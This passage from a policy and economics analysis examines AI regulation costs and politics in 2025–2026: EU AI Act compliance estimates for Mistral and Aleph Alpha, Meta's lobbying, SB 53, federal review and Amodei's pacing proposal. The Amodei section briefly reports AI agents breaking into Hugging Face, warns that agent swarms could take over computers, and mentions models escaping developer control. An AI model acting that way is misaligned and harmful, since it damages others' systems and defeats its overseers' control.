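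Draft procedural rules would give the AI Office five years to impose a fine, but six kinds of investigative step would each restart the five years, up to a total of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). The office will probably need the time, because it has a small staff and supervises some of the richest companies in the world.

### Meta outside the code

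Meta had not signed the code when enforcement began. It has the same legal duties as the signatories and must show by other means that it fulfils them. Kroet reported that companies outside the code would face more inspections, but none of the steps made public so far singles Meta out. The Commission hasn't named the recipients of its August requests. Euractiv asked Meta, Mistral and three other developers whether they had received one, and none had answered by the time it published, according to Nemko Digital's *EU orders leading AI labs to detail security practices*.

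Meta has until August 2027 to bring its older Llama models, including the 405-billion-parameter one, into compliance, so refusing to sign had little effect on Meta in the first year. Its newer models don't get this extra time. A case against Meta would also be politically difficult. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under another law in July 2026, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened a "very big price". Meta's maximum fine under the AI Act is several times as large as Google's fine.

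In July 2026 Meta did sign a separate voluntary EU code on labelling AI-generated content, along with Google, Mistral and nearly 200 other organizations, as MLex's *Meta and Google join nearly 200 organizations* reported. That code applies to AI systems and the people who use them, so Meta's choices in Europe match a preference for application-level rules. But labelling is also cheap, and it doesn't require Meta to explain what it trained its models on.

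### What Mistral asks for now

In its white paper, a playbook of 22 measures for European AI, Mistral AI asks lawmakers to clarify the documentation requirements and define the thresholds for systemic risk. It doesn't ask the EU to abolish the duties on models. The company wants no new rule to apply until the guidelines and standards for it are ready, which extends the pause letter's complaint to all new rules. Mistral also wants a single EU website for reporting incidents, and access for model developers to regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision.

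Mistral's boldest request is for a levy on the revenue of every company that sells AI models in Europe, including foreign ones, to fund new cultural work. In return, the law would protect developers from copyright liability for training on anything accessible on the web. Because the levy would be proportional to revenue, a small developer can bear it more easily than a fixed cost or a lawsuit from publishers. At a hypothetical rate of 1%, a developer with €30 million in revenue would pay €300,000 and one with €3 billion would pay €30 million. Meta might pay very little for models it gives away, depending on which revenue counts. Mistral has also opposed a French bill that would create a legal presumption that AI developers had used copyrighted works.

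Some of the other proposals would add to the rules on developers. To win public contracts, AI companies with more than €500 million in annual revenue would have to publish independently checked assessments of their environmental impact, covering carbon, water and raw materials. Mistral wants this information in the technical file under Article 53. Meta lobbied against a similar duty in 2023.

Mistral proposes its own compute threshold, above which companies training models in the EU would have to use only certified European data centres, particularly for public-sector and other critical uses. Mensch had objected to tiers in 2023. Mistral now sells computing power in Europe through Mistral Compute, and would be an obvious supplier to developers who had to leave American cloud providers.

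## Were the compliance costs fatal?

In the summer of 2023 Cédric O said that the European Parliament's approach to the AI Act "de facto prohibits the emergence of European" large language models, as AI Business' *France* reported. He was criticizing the June draft, whose Article 28b applied to foundation models of every size. Taken literally, his claim means Mistral could not have survived under that draft.

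In May 2026 O made a narrower claim. According to the Assemblée nationale record, he told the French parliamentary inquiry that the rules for large models were a problem for small companies just starting out, but not for a company like Mistral, which had raised a lot of money. The evidence is strongly against his 2023 claim as it applied to Mistral, but he may have been right about very small developers under the June draft.

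### What the published estimates measured

The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment estimated compliance costs for high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, but not for the models behind them. It put technical documentation at €20,000 to €30,000 per system and a quality management system at roughly €330,000. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) reused these figures to estimate what Article 28b would cost the developer of a general model.

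| Training computation | Internal evaluation | Outside evaluation | Documentation and quality management | Total | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | €363,000 | €101,000 | €360,000 | €824,000 | 1.34% |
| 10^25 FLOP | €483,000 | €138,000 | €360,000 | €981,000 | 0.42% |
| 10^26 FLOP | €644,000 | €410,000 | €360,000 | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

For the smallest of these models, the non-profit assumed that a developer would need five extra people for three months at San Francisco salaries, which it estimated at two to three times European ones. It assumed that outside evaluators would charge $3,000 a day for ten days a month, and that 10% of models at 10^24 FLOP and 90% at 10^26 FLOP would fail the first outside evaluation and need a second.

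The euro amounts look generous, but the percentages depend heavily on how The Future Society estimated total investment. It counted the full price of buying the chips, reasoning that leading developers usually own them, and added €41 million for a year of staff, based on half of OpenAI's 2022 payroll. At 10^24 FLOP, staff make up two thirds of the total investment of €61 million. Mistral had 22 employees in late 2023. If each cost €200,000 a year, the investment would shrink to about €24 million and the compliance share would rise to 3.5%.

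The share is much higher for a developer that rents its chips. The 30-billion-parameter model in the hiring example takes about a million chip-hours to train, which would cost $2.5 million at a hypothetical $2.50 an hour. Compliance at The Future Society's rates would add about a third to that cost. Renting the chips to train a model with only 10^23 FLOP would cost about $140,000. Documentation and quality management would still cost €360,000, and evaluations would bring the total to about €720,000 if they get cheaper at the rate The Future Society assumed. Compliance would then cost more than five times as much as the computing. A university spin-off with a small general model could reasonably have given up because of these costs.

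The Future Society also left out some costs. It priced evaluations, documentation and quality management, but not the examination of training data for bias or the summary of copyrighted material. It assumed that a developer whose model fails an evaluation pays only for a second evaluation, not for repairing the model. The organization wasn't neutral either, since it published the figures as the final negotiations approached and used them to recommend stricter rules for models trained with at least 10^24 FLOP than those then under discussion.

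The final Act removed most of these costs for small developers. Evaluations and the quality management system make up 96% of the €824,000, and neither is compulsory below the upper tier. The technical file makes up the other 4%. The copyright policy and training summary add some work that The Future Society didn't price.

### Mistral's bill in 2026

Mensch told the inquiry that Mistral had a compliance team of five, in the Assemblée nationale record of his hearing. He called this doable for a company of Mistral's size, though tiresome. The five also deal with data protection and copyright law, so counting all of them as a cost of the AI Act overstates it. The calculation below assumes that:

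- each of the five costs Mistral €150,000 a year, or €750,000 in total;
- Mistral releases two upper-tier models a year;
- the evaluations for each cost €621,000, The Future Society's figure for 10^25 FLOP.

That comes to about €2 million a year. The evaluation figure is a rough guess made for an earlier draft, and the total excludes security costs, so a bill ten times as large is also worth considering.

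| Compared with | Amount | €2 million a year | €20 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training run of Mistral Large 4 | €23 million | 9% | 87% |
| Research and development in 2026 | €1 billion | 0.2% | 2% |
| Mistral's revenue target for 2026 | €1 billion | 0.2% | 2% |
| Funding round of September 2026 | €3 billion | 0.07% | 0.7% |

The figure for the training run assumes 4,000 chips used for two months at a hypothetical €4 an hour each. Compliance looks expensive compared with that run alone, but a developer also pays for failed experiments, data, salaries and smaller models, which is why Mistral's research budget is more than 40 times the estimated cost of the run. A company deciding whether it can stay in business would do better to compare compliance costs with that budget. The September funding round would pay for 1,500 years of compliance at the lower figure and 150 years at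 the higher one.

The same method gives a low compliance cost for California's SB 1047. The Future Society's estimate of €1.4 million for a model of 10^26 FLOP is about 1.5% of the $100 million that a developer had to spend on computing before the bill covered its model. The bill's yearly audits would have added to the cost, and its duties differed from Article 28b's.

### What the fixed-cost result predicts

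In the model of identical developers, the number of developers plus one is inversely proportional to the square root of fixed costs. The 2026 figures can be used directly in that formula. For 2023, suppose that a start-up with fixed costs of €20 million a year releases three models of about 10^24 FLOP under the June draft. It pays for three sets of evaluations, three technical files and one quality management system, for a total of €1.8 million.

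The last column shows the result for the earlier invented market if every developer's fixed costs rise by the same percentage. In that market, five developers each had €100 million left to cover fixed costs of €75 million.

| Case | Rise in fixed costs | Fall in n + 1 | Developers remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral in 2026, €2 million | 0.2% | 0.1% | 5 |
| Mistral in 2026, €20 million | 2% | 1% | 5 |
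| Start-up under the June draft, €1.8 million | 9% | 4% | 5 |
| Start-up under the June draft, €18 million | 90% | 28% | 4 |

The final Act should have almost no effect on the number of companies like today's Mistral. Even if compliance costs are ten times the estimate, the Act could push out only developers that are already within 2% of losing money.

It is less clear whether the June draft would have been fatal. A 9% increase would hurt most start-ups but not close them, while a 90% increase drives one of the five out of the market. In reality the smallest would go first, because large developers would see a much smaller percentage increase. The danger to start-ups therefore depends on whether The Future Society's estimate was roughly right or far too low. Nobody could have known that in 2023 because there were no technical standards for Article 28b, which The Future Society acknowledged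 as a limitation of its estimates.

### Mistral under the rules

Mistral grew quickly. Fortune (2025) reported that it raised €385 million in December 2023 and another €600 million in 2024, at a valuation of €5.8 billion. By May 2026 it had 1,000 employees, and Mensch put its value at €12 billion. In September 2026, a month after the Commission gained the power to fine model developers, investors led by Samsung Electronics valued it at more than €21 billion, in what Mistral called the largest equity round ever completed by a European technology company. Its customers included more than 125 large companies, and it operated in 20 countries. About 75% of its revenue comes from Europe, so it did not grow by avoiding the law.

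This is good evidence that the final Act wasn't fatal to Mistral, but weaker evidence about the June draft, which never became law. Investors were also putting money into AI companies everywhere, and European customers wanted a non-American supplier. Mistral might have grown faster without the Act.

Timing is a bigger problem for O's 2023 claim. The duties on model developers began in August 2025, and a stricter version of the law is unlikely to have applied much sooner. By then Mistral had grown well beyond its 22 employees and raised almost €1 billion. The June draft could have harmed the company in 2023 only by scaring off investors in advance. Investors put in €385 million in the same month the negotiators reached their deal, though by then they could expect a milder law than the draft.

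Mensch has ranked other problems above regulation. In March 2025 he said that the regulation might have been premature and too focused on technology, but that it was "in a workable state" and not Europe's biggest problem (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU's AI regulation is far from ideal but is 'workable'*). He was more worried about the fragmented market and European companies' ambition in adopting AI. At the inquiry he described signing hundreds of documents to open legal entities in about ten European countries, each with its own tax, labour and stock-option rules. He called the lack of a single market the main burden. O told the inquiry that the first problem for European AI companies is money, and that it would remain even if everything else were perfect.

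### Aleph Alpha leaves the race

Of the two start-ups, only Aleph Alpha has a history that might seem to support the claim. It stopped competing to build large general models in 2024. Fortune's *Mistral’s secret powerbroker keeps Europe’s AI hopes alive* (2025) reported that by January 2025 well-financed start-ups in Germany and Britain had "sputtered or stopped making major models", and that Mistral was the only European company left with a plausible chance against OpenAI and Google.

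But the reasons Andrulis gave in the autumn of 2024 were commercial, chiefly the price of chips and the weak business case for a European language model. His company decided to retreat before the Act's model duties applied, and months after he had called the final text "fine". He would have found a sympathetic audience in Germany if he had blamed regulation, so his decision to cite chips instead suggests that compliance costs were not the main reason.

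The amounts support him. Even under the June draft, The Future Society's estimate of the compliance cost for a model of 10^24 FLOP is less than 1% of the price of a €100 million chip purchase. The final law would have required much less of a company below the upper tier.

Aleph Alpha didn't stop making models altogether. In October 2026 it released Kolibri, a language model for public administration and industry, dpa-AFX's *Aleph Alpha* (2026) reported. That is a narrower market than the one it first entered, and the EU's duties on models were already in force.

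Aleph Alpha also agreed in September 2026 to merge with Cohere, and the combined company will have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin, according to Soltys. Cohere (2026) promised to invest in both home countries and announced governance safeguards tied to digital sovereignty. ServerNews' *Cohere и Aleph Alpha договорились о слиянии* (2026) put the value of the combined company at $20 billion and reported that a consortium backed by the Canadian government might add $3 billion. When the two companies first announced the merger in April, the German retailer Schwarz Group planned to provide €500 million. In late October, Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Schwarz-Gruppe investiert groß in KI-Start-up Cohere* (2026) reported a large investment by Schwarz and said Cohere was concentrating on business customers instead of the mass market. Aleph Alpha lacked capital and scale, and it is getting both from a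 partner that has to follow the same European rules when it sells models in Europe.

### What a cost estimate can miss

A defender of O could accept all these figures and answer that the main burden was staff time, not salaries. By The Future Society's own assumptions, each model would need five people for three months, plus staff to support the outside evaluators, or nearly 17 months of work in total. Three models would take about 50 months of work, which is four full-time employees for a year, or almost a fifth of the staff at a company of 22. The company could hire more people, but the few specialists who can test a model are often the ones who can build it. In a small company, the founders would also have to read the law themselves.

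Delaying a release can cost more than compliance staff. If Mistral reaches its target of €1 billion in revenue, it will earn about €83 million a month. If a new model would raise that by 5%, each month of delay would cost about €4 million, twice the estimated yearly compliance bill. A delay could have done more damage in 2023, when Mistral released its first model only a few months before its December funding round. Three months of compulsory testing might have left it with nothing to show investors. The risk is smaller under the final Act, which exempts models below the upper tier from evaluation and doesn't make developers wait for approval.

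O told the inquiry that uncertainty about a rule is even worse for an entrepreneur than its severity. Mensch complained that the AI Act, data protection law and copyright law treat online data slightly differently, and that each of the 27 member states has its own enforcement body. The complaint about enforcement applies less to the duties on models, which the Commission enforces itself. When Mistral and other companies asked for a pause in July 2025, Hugo Weber of Mirakl, a French e-commerce software company, told Sifted that Mirakl was comfortable with 90% of the Act but objected to how it defined "provider" and "deployer".

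O's testimony shows how uncertainty can do harm even where the law is fairly clear. He told the deputies that a developer needs authorization once its training passes a certain amount of computation, but the developer only has to notify the Commission. When the rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, asked which articles caused the trouble, he couldn't remember. If a former digital minister can make this mistake, a founder deciding between Paris and San Francisco could easily make it too, and choose San Francisco to avoid a rule that doesn't exist. Clearer guidance would fix this without repealing the duty to notify.

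The cost of liability for altered copies of open-weight models is the hardest to estimate. With €1 billion in annual revenue, Mistral would face a maximum fine of €30 million under the Act, while damages for a €500 million disaster would equal half its revenue for the year. But the Act itself doesn't create this liability, so the objection about liability applies better to SB 1047.

O also asked whether anyone could have founded Mistral after the Act. Chatelain replied that people start AI companies in France every day. O himself started his education company after the Act became law, but it adapts other developers' models, so it offers little evidence about the cost of training one. He also told the deputies that Yann LeCun, who had signed the 2023 open letter, had just raised €1 billion in a few weeks for a new start-up with little more than an idea. Investors evidently didn't think European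 regulation made the project hopeless. But LeCun is one of the most famous AI researchers, and an unknown founder with €2 million might fare differently.

### Evidence that would settle the matter

Company accounts would be the most useful evidence if they separated the cost of the AI Act from that of data protection and copyright law. The closest figure for Mistral is Mensch's team of five, which combines all three. The AI Office could ask developers for staff hours and outside fees per model, and publish averages without naming anyone.

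Researchers could also look for delays by measuring the time between the end of training and release, before and after August 2025, and by comparing which models developers released in Europe and elsewhere. If the upper-tier duties are expensive, many models should fall just short of the 10^25 FLOP threshold, because developers would avoid crossing it. Mistral Large 4 is probably just above it, which suggests that Mistral didn't consider the extra duties worth avoiding, although one model is weak evidence.

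Answering the question about founders requires comparing the EU with Britain and Canada, which also have strong researchers and less capital than the United States but are outside the EU. If the number of new companies training their own general models fell in the EU after 2024 but held up there, O's narrower claim would look much stronger. The comparison would have to include companies that never got as far as hiring a lawyer, and founders who moved abroad before registering a company, because he says the law drives these people away.

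## Federal review, the call to slow down and the charge of protecting incumbents, 2025 to 2026

By 2026, California and New York, like the EU, had passed laws regulating AI models. Gavin Newsom, California's governor, signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act that December. Both laws leave out most of what Meta had objected to in SB 1047.

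### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act require

SB 53 applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, including any further training of the same model. Companies above that line with more than $500 million in annual revenue have most of the duties:

- They publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and have to follow it.
- With each new model, they publish a summary of their risk assessment and say how far outside evaluators took part.
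- They regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their models inside the company.
- They report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

The law defines a risk as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Smaller companies above the compute threshold must still report incidents and publish basic facts about each model. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

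Under SB 53, the developer chooses its own tests and decides whether the results are good enough. The law requires no outside audit and no means of shutting a model down, and it doesn't forbid the release of a dangerous model. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Meta earns that much from advertising in about two minutes. Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have sought uncapped damages after a disaster.

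New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill in June 2025. It would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It also covered some models distilled from larger ones, which a compute threshold would miss. Hochul negotiated changes that brought the law close to California's. The final version uses California's revenue threshold, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, and limits fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

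Meta's response to SB 53 was ambiguous. TechCrunch reported that Meta and OpenAI had lobbied against the bill, but a Meta spokesman told the outlet that it was a step in the right direction. Anthropic endorsed the bill. Meta's milder tone fits the view that liability was its main worry in 2024, since SB 53 doesn't make developers pay for harm done with altered copies of their models. Meta may also have expected the bill to pass and wanted to stay on good terms with the governor.

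### Meta's money and the effort to override state laws

A month before Newsom signed SB 53, Meta announced a California super PAC, a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections. In September 2025 it added a national one, the American Technology Excellence Project, to support state candidates friendly to AI. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta planned to spend $65 million on state elections. The same month, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

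Meta also spent $5.9 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, more than any other large technology company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). That was more than OpenAI ($2.22 million) and Anthropic ($3.53 million) together spent in the first half of the year, by the figures in digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Their spending was rising fast, though. It reached a combined record of $3.17 million in the second quarter, according to Stan's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026), and POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) describes another jump across the industry in the third. Meta's total covers every subject it lobbies on, including child safety and privacy, so it is a poor measure of how much the company cares about rules on models.

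Congress can stop state laws by overriding them, which is called preemption. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws on AI models, AI systems and automated decisions. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft urged the Senate to keep the ban. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

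The ban would have stopped a state from regulating a hiring tool as well as the model behind it, and the bill put no federal rule in place of either. This makes it harder to argue that these companies simply preferred rules on applications. They could say that they wanted national rules on uses later. Until then, general laws against discrimination would still have applied, but nobody would have had a specific duty to check the tool for bias.

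In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The White House (2026) then proposed a national framework, which Congress has not enacted. The framework recommends barring states from regulating AI development and from penalizing developers when someone else uses their models to break the law. Rob Sherman of Meta had complained in 2024 about holding developers responsible in this way for other people's conduct.

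The main bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would replace state laws with a federal one. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. It would require outside evaluators to assess companies' models and practices for catastrophic risk, and would override SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, according to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026).

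States kept legislating while Congress argued. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Newsom had signed laws that month on certifying AI evaluators and registering AI auditors, and another that forbids employers from relying solely on AI to fire or discipline workers. California therefore regulates both models and one of their uses, much as the EU does. In November the Democrats won both chambers of Congress and six more governorships. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) suggested that the states might now move faster than Congress, which would make state elections a sensible target for Meta's spending.

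### The last company to agree to federal review

The federal government can itself examine models before release, but only if the companies consent. In May 2026 Trump postponed signing an executive order on AI after technology billionaires lobbied him, Fortune (2026) reported. One objection was that a later administration could easily make a voluntary procedure compulsory.

Trump signed an order on 2 June inviting developers to give the government their most advanced models for up to 30 days before they hand them to trusted partners, so that officials can look for dangers such as help with cyberattacks. OpenAI and Anthropic were already working with the government on such tests, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to early access in May. *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes a New York Times report that Meta was the only major American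 developer that had not agreed. The administration had been pressing the company by email.

This was unlike any of Meta's earlier disputes. The review was free apart from staff time, created no liability and carried no fine. Meta may have been reluctant because it feared a precedent or a delay. Two months later, Zuckerberg wrote that no policy should delay American models by even a month, about the length of the 30-day review. A developer can prepare the release during the review, so the review need not delay it by the full 30 days, but a company in a hurry would still prefer to avoid it.

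In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocates asked Trump on 9 September to publish the government's confidential framework for the reviews. Without the text, outsiders could not judge how much the companies had agreed to.

### Two accounts of a telephone call

Some White House officials wanted a permanent regulator. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, had proposed in July that the United States set up an AI standards body modelled on FINRA, the private organization that polices American stockbrokers. FINRA is supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission and funded by the firms it regulates, some of which have representatives on its board. The AI version would test advanced models for risks before wide release, whereas FINRA approves hardly any new financial products, as 凤凰网's *消息称扎克伯格与特朗普通话 反对建立全国AI监管机构* (2026) pointed out.

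Zuckerberg discussed the plan with Trump by phone in the week of 17 August. Sophia Cai and Charles Rollet revealed the call in Politico. A senior White House official with direct knowledge of the conversation told them that Zuckerberg opposed the plan. But another person said that he didn't ask Trump to change his position, and only argued that the people appointed to the body should share Trump's generally permissive approach to AI. This person also said that Trump had placed the call. Meta declined to comment.

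The accounts differ less than they seem to. A regulator whose leaders dislike regulation would seldom hold back a model, so Zuckerberg could have got most of what he wanted without opposing the regulator itself. An official who supported the plan might also have had a motive to exaggerate Meta's opposition, and someone close to Zuckerberg might have had a motive to play it down.

The call did not end the plan, according to The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026). But the only other option under discussion was a voluntary ratings scheme like the film industry's. In *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*, Constantin (2026) concluded that the White House was debating how much self-regulation to have, and that proposals for binding review had repeatedly become voluntary after contact with the industry.

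### What Meta signed in September

On 29 September, Zuckerberg signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, along with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. Trump now prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. A company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and after release, have an internal team check that the controls work, have an outside auditor check them too, and put an independent board committee in charge of the results.

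On paper, the accord goes further than SB 53, which doesn't require an outside auditor. It also overlaps with the EU's code of practice, which Meta refused to sign in 2025. But the accord creates no legal duty, so no regulator can fine a company that ignores it. Trump called it "morally binding", and Anthropic's Amodei called it "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

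By signing, Meta accepted in principle that a developer should monitor and audit a model whatever its use, which is hard to reconcile with the view that only applications need safeguards. Meta has consistently opposed an outside body with power to enforce such duties, or a procedure that might become such a body.

### Meta's closed models and its motives

In April 2026 Meta introduced Muse Spark, its most capable model at the time, without publishing the weights. It released open-weight models again in August, but its leading models are no longer reliably open, so a rule that covers Meta's best model would not necessarily affect open-weight models.

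The June report about federal review came two months after Muse Spark, when Meta's leading model was closed and outsiders had no copies of it to alter. Liability for altered copies therefore explains that episode poorly, though it explains much of Meta's opposition to SB 1047.

The wish for cheap models also explains less of Meta's lobbying, because a proprietary model puts less pressure on competitors' prices, and Meta would want prices to stay high if it sold access to one. Fear of delay and a general dislike of binding rules could explain the lobbying whether Meta's models are open or closed.

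Meta may have been protecting its freedom to publish weights again, which it did in August, so the evidence doesn't rule out the older motives. A better test would be whether Meta opposed a law that completely exempted open-weight models, because openness could not be the reason for opposing it.

### Amodei's call to slow down

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had by contrast come to think the existing laws did too little. In June 2026 he wrote that transparency laws, export controls on chips and better data about jobs were "not enough" (Amodei, 2026, *Policy on the AI Exponential*). In September he asked the whole industry to slow down.

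Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for pacing frontier AI development. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, which could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. The second was the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over computers across the whole internet.

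His plan had three steps. First, each leading developer would give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access so they could check its training as well as its finished models. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access, regardless of what its competitors did.

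Sam Altman said the same day that OpenAI would match that commitment. Lau and colleagues reported that Elon Musk and Hassabis endorsed the essay without making similar promises. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models on 25 September, after further incidents.

### Why the companies wanted an antitrust exemption

Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" and need government support. American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict competition, and a good motive is a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding among its members. The engineers argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court held that they could not decide for the public that competition was dangerous.

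The worked example of a market with five equal developers shows why the law is so strict about agreements between competitors. When the developers compete, they charge €3 per million tokens, and each has €100 million left after running costs. If they agreed to sell only as much as a monopolist would, total sales would fall from 250 to 150 trillion tokens, the price would rise to €7, and each would have €180 million left.

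Developers that agreed to slow down training would still compete to sell the models they already had. But customers would wait longer for better ones, and each developer could spend less on research without falling behind the others. Within about a week of Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI of breaking antitrust law by coordinating the slowdown. Meta was not a defendant.

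*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". The suspicion has some basis, because an exemption broad enough to cover limits on training might also cover much ordinary collusion. A narrower one could let companies share test results and agree on safety standards with a government official present. Agreements on speed would then need a law, and the companies would have less control over the terms.

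### The leaked Anthropic bill

In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to a few congressional offices. Its rules were lighter than those in the FRONTIER Act, though critics of the company had expected strict rules that only rich companies could follow.

It would require outside evaluators to assess the most advanced models and report imminent dangers within 72 hours. The Commerce Department could ask a court to block a model only if it created a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of $1 billion in damage, according to *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The harm would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. The court would not defer to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model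 would harm its developer and users.

Under the bill, the evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, whom Hashim quoted, predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The bill would also override SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and stop states from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Nathan Calvin, who had helped write SB 1047's supporting material, thought the bill would make a dangerous model harder to block than it is now. The bill's strengths included better provisions than the FRONTIER Act's on company security and on AI that does AI research.

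Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, answered that the draft didn't include everything the company wanted. He promised to narrow the parts that override state law and was willing to reconsider the thresholds for harm, which he said came from California law. He argued that the power to block a model is substantial and that the law should guard against its abuse. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that some mistakes with advanced AI can't be undone, so the government should be able to stop a model first and argue in court afterwards.

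The draft is evidence against the simplest form of the charge that Anthropic wants rules to exclude competitors, because a cheap audit by an evaluator the company itself chooses excludes nobody. The bill could still have served Anthropic by protecting it from stricter state laws and from an unfriendly government. The Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk, and in October the Federal Trade Commission sent it and OpenAI subpoenas about recent security incidents.

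In November, Amodei (2026) outlined a much stricter law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, with compulsory audits, embedded evaluators and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. Anyone who accuses Anthropic of self-interest has to account for both proposals.

### Mistral's charge

In June 2026, and again in September, Mistral accused its American rivals of using safety fears to entrench themselves. The accusation extended Mensch's earlier argument that direct rules on models favour large companies.

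Other critics, who did not share Mistral's commercial interest, reached similar conclusions. Karpf (2026) accepted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's worry might be genuine, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down and was preparing to sell shares to the public. The conservative columnist Carney (2026) argued in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* that big business does not need to capture rules that it created.

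Economists usually trace the idea of regulatory capture to George Stigler, who argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation because it keeps newcomers out. His theory makes the charge plausible, but it can't show that a particular rule protects incumbents. To judge that, it helps to ask who would pay for the rule.

### When a rule hurts rivals more than its sponsor

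In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed that a company can profit from making its competitors' business more expensive, even if its own costs rise too and no competitor leaves the market. The economist Oliver Williamson had earlier given the example of large, mechanized coal mines, which could benefit from high wages across the industry because smaller mines used more labour and had to raise their prices.

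The condition is roughly that the market price must rise by more than the sponsor's own cost per unit. In the worked example with n equal developers, suppose a rule adds s to the sponsor's cost of serving a million tokens and r to the cost of each of its rivals. The price then rises by

(s + (n − 1)r)/(n + 1)

This is larger than s only if

r > s × n/(n − 1)

With five developers, each rival's burden has to be more than 1.25 times the sponsor's. The table applies this to the earlier market, assuming the rule costs the sponsor €0.10 per million tokens.

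| Who bears the cost | Price per million tokens | Sponsor has left | Each rival has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | €3.00 | €100 million | €100 million |
| All five equally | €3.08 | €98 million | €98 million |
| Rivals pay €0.20 | €3.15 | €105 million | €95 million |
| Rivals exempt | €3.02 | €92 million | €102 million |

A sponsor that wants to hurt its rivals therefore loses money on a rule that treats everyone alike, and loses more on a rule that exempts those rivals.

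However, most duties on model developers are fixed costs, so the sponsor gains only if those costs drive a rival out. That happened in the earlier example with one efficient developer, where the smaller companies were already close to losing money and the rule did not exempt them.

### Thresholds and licences

By this test, SB 53 and the RAISE Act are not weapons against Mistral. Most of the duties apply only to developers above both 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue. Mistral's 2026 revenue target exceeds the revenue threshold, but its largest model, Large 4, probably took only about a tenth to a quarter of the threshold computation. A start-up is even further from the thresholds. Anthropic supported a law most of whose duties apply to Anthropic but not to these competitors, so it belongs in the last row of the table.

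The exemption may not last, because the threshold is fixed and training runs keep growing. If Mistral's training computation grew 4.1-fold a year, the industry rate that a16z cited in 2024, it would reach 10^26 FLOP in roughly 11 to 19 months. By then Mistral would probably be a larger company, and the duties are cheap, since even the €1.4 million that The Future Society estimated for a model of that size is about 0.3% of $500 million. A legislature could later attach much more expensive duties to the same threshold, which Mistral has more reason to fear than SB 53 itself.

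A licence could work very differently. If every developer had to wait six months for a regulator's permission before releasing a model, an established company would keep selling the models it already had. A start-up with fixed costs of €20 million a year and no earlier model would spend €10 million before it could sell anything. If the regulator also asked for evidence of a safety record, the start-up couldn't supply any.

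A threshold would protect start-ups from such a rule, but not the companies that threaten the leaders most. A developer close to catching up with Anthropic needs a model as large as Anthropic's, so it would have to apply for a licence just as it became a serious competitor. Mistral's charge of protecting incumbents would be strongest against Altman's 2023 proposal to license the most powerful models.

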